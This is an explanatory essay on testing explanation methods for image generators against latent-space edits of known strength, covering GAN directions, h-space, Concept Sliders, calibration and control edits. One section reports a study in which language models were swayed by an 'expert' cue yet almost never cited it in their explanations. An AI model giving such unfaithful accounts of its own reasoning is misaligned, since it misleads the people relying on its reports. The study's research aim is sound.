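# Latent-space edits of known strength as ground truth for testing explanations of image generators

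## Image generators, latent directions and the edit scale

An image generator is a model that turns a list of numbers, called the latent code, into a picture, often with the help of a text prompt. A small change to the code usually makes a small change to the picture. Moving the code in certain directions, called latent directions, changes mostly one feature of the picture, such as how broadly a face smiles or how old it looks. The experimenter chooses how far to move the code along a latent direction, and this distance is the edit scale, written α.

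Because the experimenter chooses α, these edits are useful for checking explanation methods, the procedures that state which attributes, words or internal features account for a generated image and by how much. If the experimenter moves a face a known distance along the "smile" direction, an explanation of the difference between the two pictures should name the smile, state correctly whether it increased or decreased, and report a bigger change for a bigger α. The edit supplies the ground truth, the answer taken as correct when scoring the explanation. All the parts of such a test exist, most of them built to improve image-editing tools, but no established public benchmark seems to combine them in exactly this way.

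### Where the latent code sits

The older tools come from generative adversarial networks (GANs). A GAN is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One produces images and the other tries to distinguish them from real photographs, and only the first is needed to generate images after training. *GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) describes image generation as drawing a vector z at random from a fixed probability distribution and computing the image G(z) with the network G. The same z always gives the same image. StyleGAN, a widely used family of GANs, first uses an eight-layer network to convert z into a second vector w, which then feeds the later layers. A single generator can therefore have two latent codes, and a step of length 1 in z has no fixed equivalent in w.

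Diffusion models instead start from an image of pure noise and remove the noise over many steps. At each step, a network estimates how much of the current image is noise. With a deterministic sampler, the starting noise determines the whole result, so it could in principle serve as the latent code, but it works poorly for editing. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, cite earlier work in which adjusting the starting noise towards a wanted attribute gave distorted or wrong edits.

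Kwon and his co-authors instead used the activations at the bottleneck of the denoising network, and named the space of those activations h-space. In the models they studied, the network is a U-Net, which shrinks the picture through smaller and smaller grids and then expands it again, with shortcuts joining the matching levels on the way down and up. The bottleneck is the narrowest point. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) gives the size of h-space in one face model as 512 channels on an 8 × 8 grid at every denoising step. That is 32,768 numbers per step, compared with 196,608 in the 256 × 256 colour image.

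Unlike a GAN's code, h does not determine the whole image, because the shortcuts carry information around the bottleneck. When Haas and colleagues swapped all the bottleneck activations between two generated people and held the noise fixed, high-level content such as gender swapped but the background stayed the same.

### The edit and its scale

In either kind of model the edit is an addition:

z′ = z + αd, where d has length 1.

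In a constructed example with three numbers instead of 512, the code is z = (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) and some procedure has returned (3, 0, 4) as the smile direction. That vector has length 5, so dividing by 5 gives d = (0.6, 0, 0.8). With α = 2, the edited code is (1.7, −1.0, 3.6), which is 2 units from the original. With α = −2, the same calculation gives (−0.7, −1.0, 0.4), which should reduce the smile. Without the division by 5, α = 2 would have moved the code 10 units. Published methods differ on whether they divide by the length, and they also use other letters for α.

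Unlike a GAN edit, an h-space edit is added at every edited denoising step, so the method must also specify which parts of the step it affects. Each step combines a prediction of the finished image with a component pointing back towards the current noisy one, both computed from the network's noise estimate. Kwon and colleagues prove that if an edit shifts the noise estimate in both terms, the two shifts almost cancel. Their asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) therefore uses the shifted estimate only for the predicted image. In an illustrative calculation with their formula, halfway through the noise schedule and with a step variance of 0.001, about 0.0007 of the shift remains when it enters both terms and about 0.7 remains when it enters one.

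Yet Haas and colleagues applied the shift to both terms and still got usable, though weaker, edits. Perhaps the small remaining effects add up over hundreds of steps. For the same shift and the same α, the strength of the edit depends on a sampler setting that does not appear in z′ = z + αd.

### Directions from labelled images

The most direct way to find a smile direction is to compare the latent codes of smiling and unsmiling faces. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) scored generated faces for five attributes (pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses) and, for each one, fitted a flat boundary separating positive from negative latent codes. The attribute's direction is the unit vector perpendicular to this boundary. The smile boundary correctly classified 96.9% of clear-cut validation cases and 78.5% of the full set of 480,000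 random samples, where many faces are presumably somewhere between smiling and not.

Here one unit of α is one standard deviation of the random codes, because the codes come from a standard normal distribution and their positions along any unit direction have a standard deviation of 1. Shen and colleagues calculate that fewer than one code in a million lies more than 5 units from a given boundary. An edit with α = 2 is therefore substantial but stays within the range of ordinary codes, while α = 10 gives a code that random sampling would almost never produce. Shen and colleagues also predict that the attribute score should rise by λα, where λ is a constant for each attribute. In the three-number case above, the code's position along d goes from 1.9 to 3.9, and if λ were 0.3 the smile score would rise by 0.6.

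A difference of means is simpler still. Haas and colleagues ran an attribute classifier over generated faces, took the highest and lowest scorers on each attribute, and averaged the difference between their h-space activations. They did not rescale the result to length 1, so one unit of their edit scale is the average gap between the two groups and depends on how extreme those groups are. If an attribute followed a normal curve, the gap between the averages of the upper and lower halves of the population would be 1.6 standard deviations, and the gap between those of the top and bottom tenths would be 3.5. Two teams using the same generator and classifier could therefore end up with units that differ by a factor of two if they picked their examples differently.

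### Directions without labels

Labelling takes effort and restricts the search to attributes someone thought of in advance. Härkönen and colleagues worked without labels. They drew many random codes, converted them to StyleGAN's w, and ran principal component analysis on the results. This standard technique finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the next most spread-out direction at right angles to it, and so on. They edited images by adding chosen amounts of these components to w. Across the models they examined, the first 20 or so components controlled large-scale properties such as layout and viewpoint, and later ones changed appearance and detail.

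One unit along a component is one unit of distance in w. The cloud is by construction wide along the first component and narrow along the hundredth, so the same α is a modest move along the first but possibly an extreme one along the hundredth. For BigGAN, another GAN, the components were computed from an inner layer's activations and then carried back to z by regression. The edit scale is therefore in units of the inner layer, and the regression determines the length of the resulting vector in z.

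The other label-free method starts from a single image. A network's Jacobian is a table of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. Its leading singular vectors are the unit-length input changes that affect the output most. Haas and colleagues computed them for the step from h to the noise estimate and found small local edits, such as closing the eyes or raising the eyebrows. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Semantic Latent Directions in Diffusion Models*, Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023) applied the same method to the earlier step, from the noisy image to h.

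A Jacobian is accurate only for very small moves from the image where it is computed. In the scheme of Park and colleagues, a user who wants a stronger edit cannot just raise α, because the old direction may no longer suit the new position. The procedure instead takes a step, adjusts the direction and steps again, so doubling the strength means taking two steps along two different vectors. Park and colleagues found that the leading directions of different images overlap a good deal at the noisiest step, enough to average them into directions that work for any image, but they warn against relying on this later in the denoising. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up by much the same team, kept the local approach and edited along basis vectors at particular steps.

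### Directions from contrasting prompts, and the claims for h-space

A latent direction can be found using a pair of phrases instead of labelled images. Asyrp does this with CLIP, a model that places matching images and texts close together in a shared space. For a smile, Kwon and colleagues took the vector from "face" to "smiling face" in that space and searched for a shift Δh that would move the image in the same direction. The objective also penalised changes to the original image. The size of Δh depends on how the objective weighted these two goals, so one unit of α means the smile edit learned with that weighting, and a different weighting would give a different unit.

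The edit scale also depends on the number of denoising steps. Training used 40 steps and generation used 1,000, so each step's shift was multiplied by 40/1,000 to keep the total shift the same. The edit was active for a longer stretch of the denoising process when the attribute needed a large visual change, such as turning a photograph into a Pixar character.

The method became influential because of the properties claimed for h-space. Two of them matter most for using α to measure edit strength. The first is that the same shift has the same effect on different images. The second, in the paper's wording, is that "Linear changes in this space lead to linear changes in attributes." Together, these claims imply that the attribute change equals kα, with the same constant k for every image. The response curve, which gives the attribute change for each edit scale, would then be a straight line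 through zero, and one measurement of k would be enough to convert any α into an amount of smile.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's wording suggests. For the first property, the paper shows that a smile shift optimised on one face also made other faces smile, and that averaging the shifts from 20 random images gave almost identical pictures. For the second, it shows rows of faces changing gradually as the smile shift is scaled up, down and below zero, even though the negative direction was never used in training. The pictures are striking, but the paper doesn't plot measured smile against α, and a gradual change could still rise steeply and then flatten rather than being linear.

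In the user study, 80 participants preferred Asyrp to an earlier method (88% to 12% for natural attribute change on ordinary face edits), but the study measured the quality of the edits, not their proportionality. Most of the published examples also do not apply the same shift to every image, because in nearly all the experiments a small network computes a new Δh from each image's own activations.

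Later papers have mostly stated weaker versions of these properties. Haas and colleagues write that the size of the shift controls the strength of the edit, and Park and colleagues describe local linearity. Work on GANs had already shown a limit for large shifts. In Shen and colleagues' gender edits, faces stopped looking like the same person past about 5 units.

### Concept Sliders: scaling a change to the model

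With Concept Sliders the thing being scaled is no longer a code or an activation. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, alter the generator's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Where a layer has weight matrix W₀, the edited model uses

W = W₀ + αΔW.

ΔW is low-rank: it is the product of two thin matrices, so it has few free parameters. A 1,000 × 1,000 layer at rank 4 needs 8,000 instead of a million. The restriction reportedly improves precision as well as reducing computation, since training without it gave less exact edits and poorer images.

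Roughly, an age slider is an adaptor trained on a frozen model's noise estimates for "person", "old person" and "young person". The adaptor learns to reproduce the "person" estimate plus η, a number fixed beforehand, times the difference between the "old person" and "young person" estimates. To stop the edit from changing race along with age, the old–young contrast is repeated with race named on both sides. For things that are hard to put into words, such as the shape of an eyebrow, the adaptor is trained on pairs of images instead, fitted at +1 to one image in each pair and at −1 to the other.

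One unit of α is one whole trained adaptor. For an image-pair slider, that should be about half the difference between the two images in a pair. For a text slider, it depends on η, and Gandikota and colleagues note that raising α at generation time strengthens the edit just as retraining with a larger η does. A slider trained at η = 2 and used at α = 1 should behave much like one trained at η = 1 and used at α = 2, so the unit of α is arbitrary. Gandikota and colleagues also switch the adaptor off for the first denoising steps to preserve the layout, and the number of steps skipped presumably affects the strength too.

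They did measure the effect of one slider in units independent of the slider itself. They used face-parsing software to find the eye region and reported that moving along the eye-size slider increased the average eye area 2.75 times.

### Why α = 2 in one method is not α = 2 in another

The label α = 2 on a smile edit means different things for different methods. With a GAN boundary, it means two standard deviations of the random codes. With a difference of means, it means twice the average gap between broadly smiling and unsmiling faces. With a slider, it means doubling the change in weights. These are lengths in three different spaces, so no conversion factor exists between them.

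Making every direction unit length is not enough to make their edit strengths comparable. In h-space, one can normalise either the vector for each denoising step or the combined vector for all steps. If each of 1,000 steps gets its own unit vector, the combined vector has length about 32, so "one unit" differs by that factor between the two conventions. Directions of the same length can also change the image by very different amounts. Haas and colleagues compared principal components with random directions of the same length and found that the random ones barely changed the image at small scales and ruined it at large ones. Only measuring the finished images can put two methods on one scale. Converting α into units of measured attribute change in this way is called calibration.

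Recent editing methods measure strength in a wider range of units. Some still edit at the bottleneck. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) describes Asyrp's three-stage process as part of its own method, and *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies h-space guidance to artistic style in latent diffusion models, which denoise a compressed version of the image. Kwon and colleagues had left that case open because the latent meaning might differ in such models. Many recent generators, however, have no U-Net. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 are transformers trained as flow models, which learn a path from noise to image. They have no U-Net-style bottleneck, so editing methods have moved to other parts of the pipeline.

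*SAEdit* (Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) edits the text encoding. It trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses each word's encoding as a long list of features with only a few active at a time. Comparing prompts such as "a woman" and "a woman laughing" shows which features represent laughing, and the edit adds those features to the encoding of the word "woman", with a setting ω that controls the strength. At ω = 0 the encoding is unchanged. The strength applied at denoising step t is e^(tω) − 1, up to a ceiling. At t = 1, raising ω from 1 to 2 therefore raises the applied strength from 1.7 to 6.4, unless it reaches the ceiling. Treating ω as the true level of change would assume a proportionality that the researchers deliberately avoided.

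*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) compares several current editors of this sort, including an extension of Concept Sliders to flow transformers. It treats 1 as the maximum strength for one of them, Kontinuous Kontext. *FlowSlider* (2026) tests its own editor at strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, using the same random seed so that only the strength varies. Its lowest tested strength is therefore the same number as the maximum for Kontinuous Kontext. *FlowSlider* also notes a more basic limit, which is that an existing collection of editing tasks includes changes that do not naturally come in degrees, such as turning a dog into a cat. It is hard to say what a known strength would mean for those edits.

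### No answer key for ordinary images

Suppose someone prompts a generator for "a chef in a kitchen" and gets a smiling, grey-haired man. The smile may come from the word "chef", the starting noise, a pattern learned from the training photographs, or some combination of these. One explanation method might attribute most of the smile to the word, and another might attribute it to an internal feature. Nobody can check either explanation, because nobody knows how much each cause contributed.

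People who build editing tools face a small version of this problem when they find a direction without labels. Haas and colleagues write that the effects of such a direction "must be interpreted manually", which means that a person looks at a row of pictures and picks a word. The word can be wrong, or right only for some pictures. Härkönen and colleagues describe a BigGAN direction that makes images bluer, which might mean winter for one class of object and nighttime for another. Someone who had seen only the first class would confidently name it "winter". An ordinary generated image has no known direction to check an explanation against, so the person judging the explanation can only decide whether it sounds plausible, and a wrong explanation can sound as plausible as a right one.

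## What is assumed when the edit scale counts as the true level of change

The edit scale α serves as the correct answer when testing an explanation of an edited image, provided that α stays hidden from the explanation method. CEBaB, a benchmark for explanations of language models, similarly uses restaurant reviews that people have rewritten. The image example below is constructed.

### Running the test

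1. Choose the attributes and find a latent direction for each, using one set of images. Keep another set for the test.
2. Fix the seed of each test image, so that the starting noise and any later random choices are the same in every version.
3. Generate each image at a grid of scales that includes zero, say α = −3, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3.
4. Remove the scales from file names and metadata, and shuffle the pictures.
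5. Give the explanation method pairs of pictures with the same seed, and ask which attribute changed, in which direction and by how much.
6. Compare each report with the difference in α.

With 100 faces and five attributes, this takes 100 × (1 + 5 × 6) = 3,100 images, since all five attributes share the unedited picture. Most pairs would compare an edited picture with the unedited one, but a pair at α = −1 and α = 2 also works, with a true difference of 3.

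Separate test images are needed because a promising result can disappear on new ones. This happened in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), which studied whether language models' explanations of their own answers draw on the real cause. The models received multiple-choice questions with an added sentence claiming that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. In the three main models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, yet in two of them fewer than 2% of the explanations attributed the answer to the expert. Eftekharizadeh then edited the models' activations along a direction representing the cue, to test whether the explanations depended on it. In a smaller fourth model, erasing that direction had a small but statistically clear effect on the questions used to settle the design, but the effect disappeared on new questions.

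### The control edits

At α = 0 the correct report is that nothing changed. The baseline picture should go through the same pipeline as the edited ones, because the pipeline may alter images by itself. In *From Activation to Intervention*, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026) edited an image encoder's activations with a sparse autoencoder and turned the result back into pictures. The autoencoder reproduces activations imperfectly even without an edit, so they kept the original activations and added only the change due to the edit. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) checks for this problem in counterfactual images by making an edit that should do nothing and measuring how much the picture changes, a test it calls "composition".

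Reversing the sign of α should reverse the reported change. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* uses a related check called "reversibility", which applies an edit, then its opposite, and compares the result with the original. A plain GAN edit always passes this check, since z + αd − αd = z. The check becomes informative when the second edit starts from the finished image, or when the direction is recalculated at each new position, as in the method of Park and colleagues.

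A method should not report smiling when the edit uses a random direction of the same length as the smile direction. But this control can be too easy to pass. Haas and colleagues found that random directions in h-space barely change the picture at small scales, so there may be nothing to report. Eftekharizadeh also used a harder control, a direction fitted by the same procedure after shuffling the labels. In Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with about 3 billion parameters, erasing the cue direction clearly did more than erasing random directions with realistic geometry, so the result would have passed if that had been the only control. But directions from shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect.

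The image equivalent is to shuffle the smile labels among the faces and fit a "smile" direction to the shuffled labels. In h-space, where the activations of real images spread out much more in some directions than in others, the fitted direction should produce more visible changes than a random one. Several shuffles are needed, because the direction from a single shuffle could resemble the real smile direction by chance.

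Running the same seed and scale twice should give the same picture and the same report, while using many different seeds shows how much the reports depend on which face is generated.

### Four quantities behind one number

In a hypothetical example, an experimenter requests a smile edit with a scale of α = 2. The latent code moves 2 units, a smile classifier's score rises from 0.35 to 0.60, and 7 of 20 viewers say that the edited face smiles more than the original. Scoring an explanation against α treats as interchangeable the requested scale, the movement of the latent code, the change in the smile in the image, and the change people perceive.

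The edit scale equals the displacement for a plain edit z′ = z + αd, if d has length 1 and the displacement is measured where the edit is added. This isn't true of many other edits. For features of small image patches, Gu and colleagues multiply the feature's existing activity by a factor γ, so the displacement is (γ − 1) times that activity. With γ = 3 and a unit-length direction, a patch with activity 5 moves 10 units and a patch with activity 0.5 moves 1. For features of the whole image, they set the strength s as a fraction of the combined size of all the patch activations, so s = 0.1 means a 10% displacement for every image. A Concept Slider adds αΔW to a layer's weights, which displaces an activation by αΔWx, where x is the layer's input, so the displacement varies between images even when α is fixed.

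Eftekharizadeh checked for this problem by recording the "realized edit magnitude", which is how much each edit actually changed the activations. All the directions had length 1. One kind of edit erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaced that component with its value under a different cue. Neither had a strength setting, so the edits were nominally equal, but their actual sizes could differ. For an activation of (6, 1), erasing along the first axis removes 6 and erasing along the second removes 1.

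The edits to the language models differed greatly in size. In Qwen3-8B, erasing the shuffled-label directions changed the activations 1.5 to 1.7 times as much as erasing the cue direction, and erasing the random directions changed them 3.3 to 3.5 times as much. Llama-3.2-1B produced the only result that met the study's criterion for a cue-specific effect. That result came from replacement edits, where the cue edit was roughly three times as large as the shuffled-label edits and twelve times as large as the random ones, so it may reflect a specific effect of the cue or just the larger edit. Some comparisons were fair, including the one in Llama-3.2-3B where shuffled labels reproduced most of the effect and the median size ratio was 0.83 to 1.04.

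The audit shows that "equal length" doesn't sufficiently describe a control whenever the edit depends on the activations already there, as it does with sliders and multiplied features. The audit covers only language models and edits that erase or replace, so it doesn't imply that two additive GAN edits with α = 2 have different sizes at the point of addition. Displacement is easy to record, so a test may as well include it for every image.

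A recorded displacement also helps to tell a bad direction from a weak edit. *RolloutFaith* (2026) works with visual world models, which generate the successive frames of something like a video game. It takes a reference correction known to help, rescales it to the size of another editing tool's edit, and compares the two. In one case, the rescaled reference helped only a little while the full-size reference helped a lot, so the tool's edits had mostly been too small. In another, the rescaled reference still helped but the tool's edit made things worse at the same size, so the tool's direction was at fault.

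The same latent displacement can change an attribute by different amounts in different images. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) used StyleGAN2 to make 1,000 sets of eight faces, varying gender, skin tone and hair length to test gender classifiers. They moved every face to the neutral point predicted by their linear models, then applied the same step sizes to all of them. The amount of change still varied from set to set. In one published example, the generator was set to produce a woman, but the annotators saw a man. The researchers kept 5,713 of the 8,000 images after removing faces that looked fake or fell between the intended categories.

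Balakrishnan and colleagues used human judgements as the ground truth instead of the generator's intended values. Their design is close to the test described here, so their choice is a reason for caution about using the edit scale α directly. Human judgements are not very expensive to collect. The study gathered about 520,000 of them, five per attribute for each image, in around ten hours. At 1.2 cents each, the pay was about $6,200.

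Classifiers and people can also disagree about how much an edit changed an image. *Transparent Model of Unabridged Data (TMUD)* (2021) moved photographs of faces along a StyleGAN gender direction and reported that viewers could detect only very subtle differences where gender classifiers detected substantial ones. It takes the classifiers' response as support for the direction. The classifiers may instead be sensitive to details that people don't notice or don't associate with gender. Either way, an explanation that accurately described what a viewer would see would score poorly against the classifiers.

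The right ground truth depends on the claim being tested. A claim about what someone did to the model's internals can be checked against the displacement, while a claim about the picture needs to be checked against the measured attribute change. If an explanation is meant to describe differences viewers can see, it should be checked against their own judgements.

### What has to be true for α to be the answer

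When an explanation method's output disagrees with the edit scale α, attributing the error to the method requires five assumptions: the edit direction changes the named attribute, a larger scale produces more of that attribute, this relation is the same across images, nothing else changes, and the method has no direct access to the scale.

All the other assumptions depend on the direction changing the attribute it is named after. If a "smile" direction mostly opens the mouth, a method that correctly reports an open mouth loses points, and the scores for naming attributes become worthless. A direction can separate labelled examples well without causing the change, though good separation is the usual reason for trusting one, as in Shen and colleagues' 96.9% for clear-cut smiles. Eftekharizadeh's cue directions reconstructed held-out activation differences very well (R² between 0.94 and 0.97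 in the three main models), yet edits along them had either almost no effect or an effect that shuffled labels largely reproduced. Much better evidence comes from editing new faces and having the results judged by people or by a classifier that wasn't used to find the direction. Balakrishnan and colleagues generally avoided classifiers even when labelling the original faces, because a classifier that mixes up correlated attributes would produce a direction that mixes them up too.

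The next assumption is that a larger edit scale produces more of the attribute. If this is false, scores for size are invalid, though the method may still deserve credit for the right attribute and sign. Ranking edits by size requires only a weak version of the assumption, that the attribute keeps increasing with scale. Treating α = 4 as twice α = 2 is a stronger claim, and it requires the increase to be proportional to scale, or else calibration. *ELROND* (2026) gives decent support for the weak version in a diffusion model. It varied the edit strength from 1 to 100 for one concept, "Monster", with 2,000 images at each setting. Both of its measures, the variety of the images and their match to the prompt, changed smoothly and without reversals, but they are only indirect evidence about a named attribute. Below a strength of 10, the match to the prompt hardly changed and variety grew slowly,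 so a method that reported little difference between strengths 1 and 10 could be right even though it would seem to miss a tenfold increase.

The response can also change abruptly. *SALVE* (2025), which edits an image classifier instead of a generator, suppressed a "church" feature by increasing amounts. The classifier's accuracy on churches stayed stable up to a threshold, then dropped sharply. Equal steps in α have very different effects on the two sides of such a threshold.

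If the relation between scale and attribute differs across images, the edit scale is valid only for comparing versions of the same face. A face with a broad grin has less room to smile more than a neutral one, and a method that correctly reports a smaller change for the grinning face will look erratic if α is the same for both. The best reason to accept a common relation is Kwon and colleagues' finding that applying the average of 20 images' smile shifts gave nearly the same pictures as applying the individual shifts. The varying results of Balakrishnan and colleagues are evidence against it. A tester can avoid assuming a common relation by asking the method to put the seven versions of a single face in order.

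The premise most likely to be false in practice is that the edit changes nothing else. When it fails, the test counts correct reports of side effects as false alarms. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' first attempts, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. They then made the hair direction orthogonal to the boundary normals of the other attributes, and the unwanted change was no longer apparent in their examples. The skin-colour direction needed almost no adjustment. That some side effects can be removed is the strongest reason to think the premise can hold at least approximately. But this method works only for attributes the experimenters have listed, and Balakrishnan and colleagues had not listed earrings, which they later found may have mattered.

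*CASL* (2026) proposes an Editing Precision Ratio, which compares the change in the target attribute's classifier score with the changes in the other attributes' scores. It would be useful for screening directions, but the target term uses absolute changes, so an edit that reduced smiles when it should have increased them would get the same value.

Lastly, treating α as the true level of change assumes that the method being tested cannot simply read α. This is easy to defend for a method given only the pictures, provided the file names don't reveal α, but hard to defend for one with access to the latent codes. In the three-number example from earlier, subtracting (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) from (1.7, −1.0, 3.6) gives (1.2, 0, 1.6), which has length 2, so the method recovers α exactly without using any picture of a face. The problem is less obvious when the edit and the explanation use the same internal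 features. Even a method given only pictures could detect the distortion that comes with large edits and report it as a large smile. Testing with random and shuffled-label directions helps, because a method that responds to displacement or distortion will also report large changes for them.

### When the report and the edit scale disagree

If the method is accurate and all five premises hold, its report will match α. A mismatch therefore means that the method is inaccurate or at least one premise is false, but it doesn't show which.

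Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes a similar difficulty with explanations of predictive models. The "blame problem" is that an evaluator cannot tell whether a poor result is the fault of the explanation or of the model it explains. For example, an explanation method may correctly identify a bird's body as important to how a classifier labels a photograph. If the evaluator blanks out the body and the classifier still classifies the picture as a bird, the explanation scores poorly, although the fault may lie with the classifier's response to a strange, blanked-out picture.

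Synthetic data has a similar problem. Researchers can generate data from a formula with known feature importances, train a model on it and score explanations against the formula. But the model may have learned something else, and an accurate explanation of the model would then contradict the formula. Akhavan Rahnama argues that the only way to avoid the problem is to take the ground truth from the explained model itself, which is possible when the model is simple enough. In a logistic regression, the log odds of an answer are a sum of terms, each a weight times a feature value, so each feature's contribution can be read off. However, an explanation method that succeeds on such a simple model may not succeed on the complicated models that people need explained.

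A latent edit partly avoids the blame problem, because the displacement αd is a fact about the generator under test and we don't have to assume that the generator learned it. But the word "smile" comes from labels, a classifier or a person looking at pictures, and may not fit what the direction does. The blame problem therefore remains whenever the score depends on the attribute's name or on how much of the attribute a given displacement produces.

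The remedy is to test the ground truth before using it to test explanations. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, did this for a language model that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". They built a reference set of internal features from known attributes of the sentences, such as the two names and their order. Before using this set to judge features found without labels, they ran the same tests on it and confirmed that it could reproduce and control the model's behaviour. They also accounted for the size of edits, since replacing the whole activation will always produce the intended change.

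In the image test, the controls can narrow down the fault if someone also measures the attribute change:

| Observation | Most likely fault |
|---|---|
| The method reports a change at α = 0, and the two pictures are identical | The explanation method |
| The method reports more smile at both +2 and −2, while viewers see more at +2 and less at −2 | The explanation method |
| The method reports a smile for random edits of length 2, and viewers see none | The explanation method, which may be tracking displacement or distortion |
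| Neither the method nor the viewers find more smile at α = 2 | The direction, or a scale too small to matter |
| The method reports an older face, and viewers agree | The ground truth, which omits a side effect |
| The reported sizes match α for some faces only, and a smile classifier shows the same pattern | The assumption of one relation for all faces |

These diagnoses depend on the accuracy of the second measurement. For example, if the explanation method and the smile classifier both rely on CLIP, they could make the same mistake, and their agreement would make a correct α look wrong.

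Eftekharizadeh also sensibly limits the verdict from a failed control to "not established". If a method misses smile edits at α = 1 and 2, its accuracy has not been established for those edits, but it might still do well on larger edits or other attributes.

### Amazon's reference faces

In *Towards Quantitative Evaluation Metrics for Image Editing Approaches*, Cohen Hochberg, Anschel and colleagues at Amazon built reference pictures for edited faces so that they could rank editing methods. They wanted an evaluation that was more systematic than favourable examples and cheaper than user studies. For this they needed pictures of the same person with only one attribute changed. They had no real dataset of this kind, so they made one with GAN-Control, a generator that lets the user set attributes such as pose, age and smile. They removed the backgrounds, which they could not control.

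The editor under test starts from a base picture, such as a face looking straight ahead. It finds a latent code in its own generator that roughly reproduces the face, a step known as GAN inversion, and then moves the code by various amounts to turn the head. For each reference picture, say one with the head turned 15 degrees, an attribute classifier picks the edited picture closest to 15 degrees. The score is the perceptual distance between the two pictures, measured on neural network features rather than raw pixels and averaged over 1,000 identities.

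The score, a distance, was first checked on an editor deliberately made worse in ten levels, from 0 (no damage) to 9. One kind of damage blended a second face into the starting picture, and the other added increasingly large steps along other latent directions. The distance rose with the damage in both cases. A test of explanations could use the second kind by adding a known amount of age to a smile edit and checking whether the method reports both changes.

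The team then compared three published editors, e4e, HFGI and HyperStyle. Of these, e4e reproduced the unedited faces least accurately but degraded less than the other two as the edits grew, most clearly for head turns. This agreed with earlier papers on the three editors.

For the user study, five people judged each of 1,000 faces at 19 attribute settings, giving 95,000 judgements in all. The score's rankings agreed with people's choices in 85.2% of cases for pose, 80.0% for age and 86.7% for smile. These figures exclude cases where the platform's confidence in the collective answer was 0.7 or lower, so they describe the easier comparisons. Only about 300 to 400 faces per setting remained. The participants also had to choose the most realistic image of the person, so their answers are weak evidence of whether the amount of smile was right.

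The researchers acknowledge three weaknesses. GAN-Control sometimes changes other attributes slightly. A given 20-year-old could plausibly look many different ways at 40, so a perfect editor's output could still differ from the reference. And perceptual distance compares pictures location by location, so it works poorly when many different pictures would be acceptable. They expect GAN-Control's small errors to average out over a large dataset. Random errors would average out, but if the generator made faces smile a little more whenever it made them older, that bias would remain no matter how many faces were included.

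Scoring an explanation is in some ways easier than scoring an editor. Scoring an editor requires a reference picture, even though a person could look many different ways at 40. The reference for an explanation only has to specify an attribute, a sign and a size. Side effects should also be scored differently. If a smile edit lengthens the hair, the editor should lose points, but an explanation that mentions the hair should gain them.

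The edit scale α doesn't enter the score, because the classifier matches pictures by their measured attribute. An editor that needs α = 5 for a 15-degree turn and one that needs α = 0.5 are compared at the same 15 degrees. A test of explanations could drop α only if it had another measure of edit strength. GAN-Control's settings could serve, since they are in degrees for pose and years for age, which mean the same thing for every generator. Someone would still have to check that a face set to 40 looks 40.

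## How different kinds of explanation can be compared with an edit scale

To be scored against α, an explanation must name an attribute and give a signed amount, such as "smile, +2". Hardly any explanation method returns that. Some return a weight for each word in a prompt, and others return a sentence, a distance between internal vectors or an average slope. The tester therefore has to convert the output first, and a careless conversion can lose or add information.

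Most conversions end with a change of units. Suppose a method reports 0.12 for α = 1 and 0.24 for α = 2 on a set of practice faces. Dividing its reports by 0.12 puts them on the scale of α, so a report of 0.30 on a new face becomes 2.5. The tester should fix this factor before the test, because fitting a separate factor for each test face would hide errors in size. The factor must also be positive, because a negative one could make a method that always got the sign wrong look perfect.

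### Weights for words

Dehghani, Aslansefat and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the Mind of an Instruction-based Image Editing using SMILE*, studied editors that change a picture according to a written instruction. Their method gives each word of the instruction a weight for its influence on the result. Dehghani (2025), in *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE*, calls the method gSMILE and extends it to language models, but reports the same accuracy scores for the image editors. It works as follows:

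1. Edit a picture with the full instruction, such as "Transform the weather to make it snowing", and keep the result as the baseline.
2. Drop some of the words, edit the same input picture with the shortened instruction, and repeat for many different subsets of words.
3. Convert each result into features with DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into numbers describing its content. Then compute the Wasserstein distance from the baseline, which is the least total movement that turns one set of numbers into the other.
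4. Discard results whose distance from the baseline could be due to chance, judging by 100,000 random regroupings of the features.
5. Give each shortened instruction a weight of exp(−(δ/σ)²), where δ is its distance in meaning from the full instruction and σ controls how quickly the weight falls.
6. Fit a weighted linear regression that predicts the image distance from which words were present. The coefficients measure each word's influence, and a heatmap displays them.

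Suppose that dropping "snowing" moves the result 0.8 from the baseline and dropping "the" moves it 0.05. "Snowing" then gets a much larger weight. But a distance is never negative, so the weight measures how much the picture changed, not whether there was more or less snow. The coefficients can be negative, because a word that matters brings the result closer to the baseline when it is present, but their sign doesn't show whether the amount of snow increased or decreased either.

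Step 4 also discards cases where dropping a word changes nothing, even though they are good evidence that the word doesn't matter.

For their ground truth, Dehghani and her co-authors assigned 1 to keywords in the instruction and 0 to all other words. They tested ten instructions on one picture and one instruction on ten pictures, with 30 shortened instructions each time. The table below gives accuracy; F1, which is high only if the heatmap marks most of the keywords and few other words; and AUROC, the chance that a keyword gets a larger weight than a non-keyword.

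| Editor | Test | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | Ten instructions | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Instruct-Pix2Pix | Ten pictures | 0.96 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
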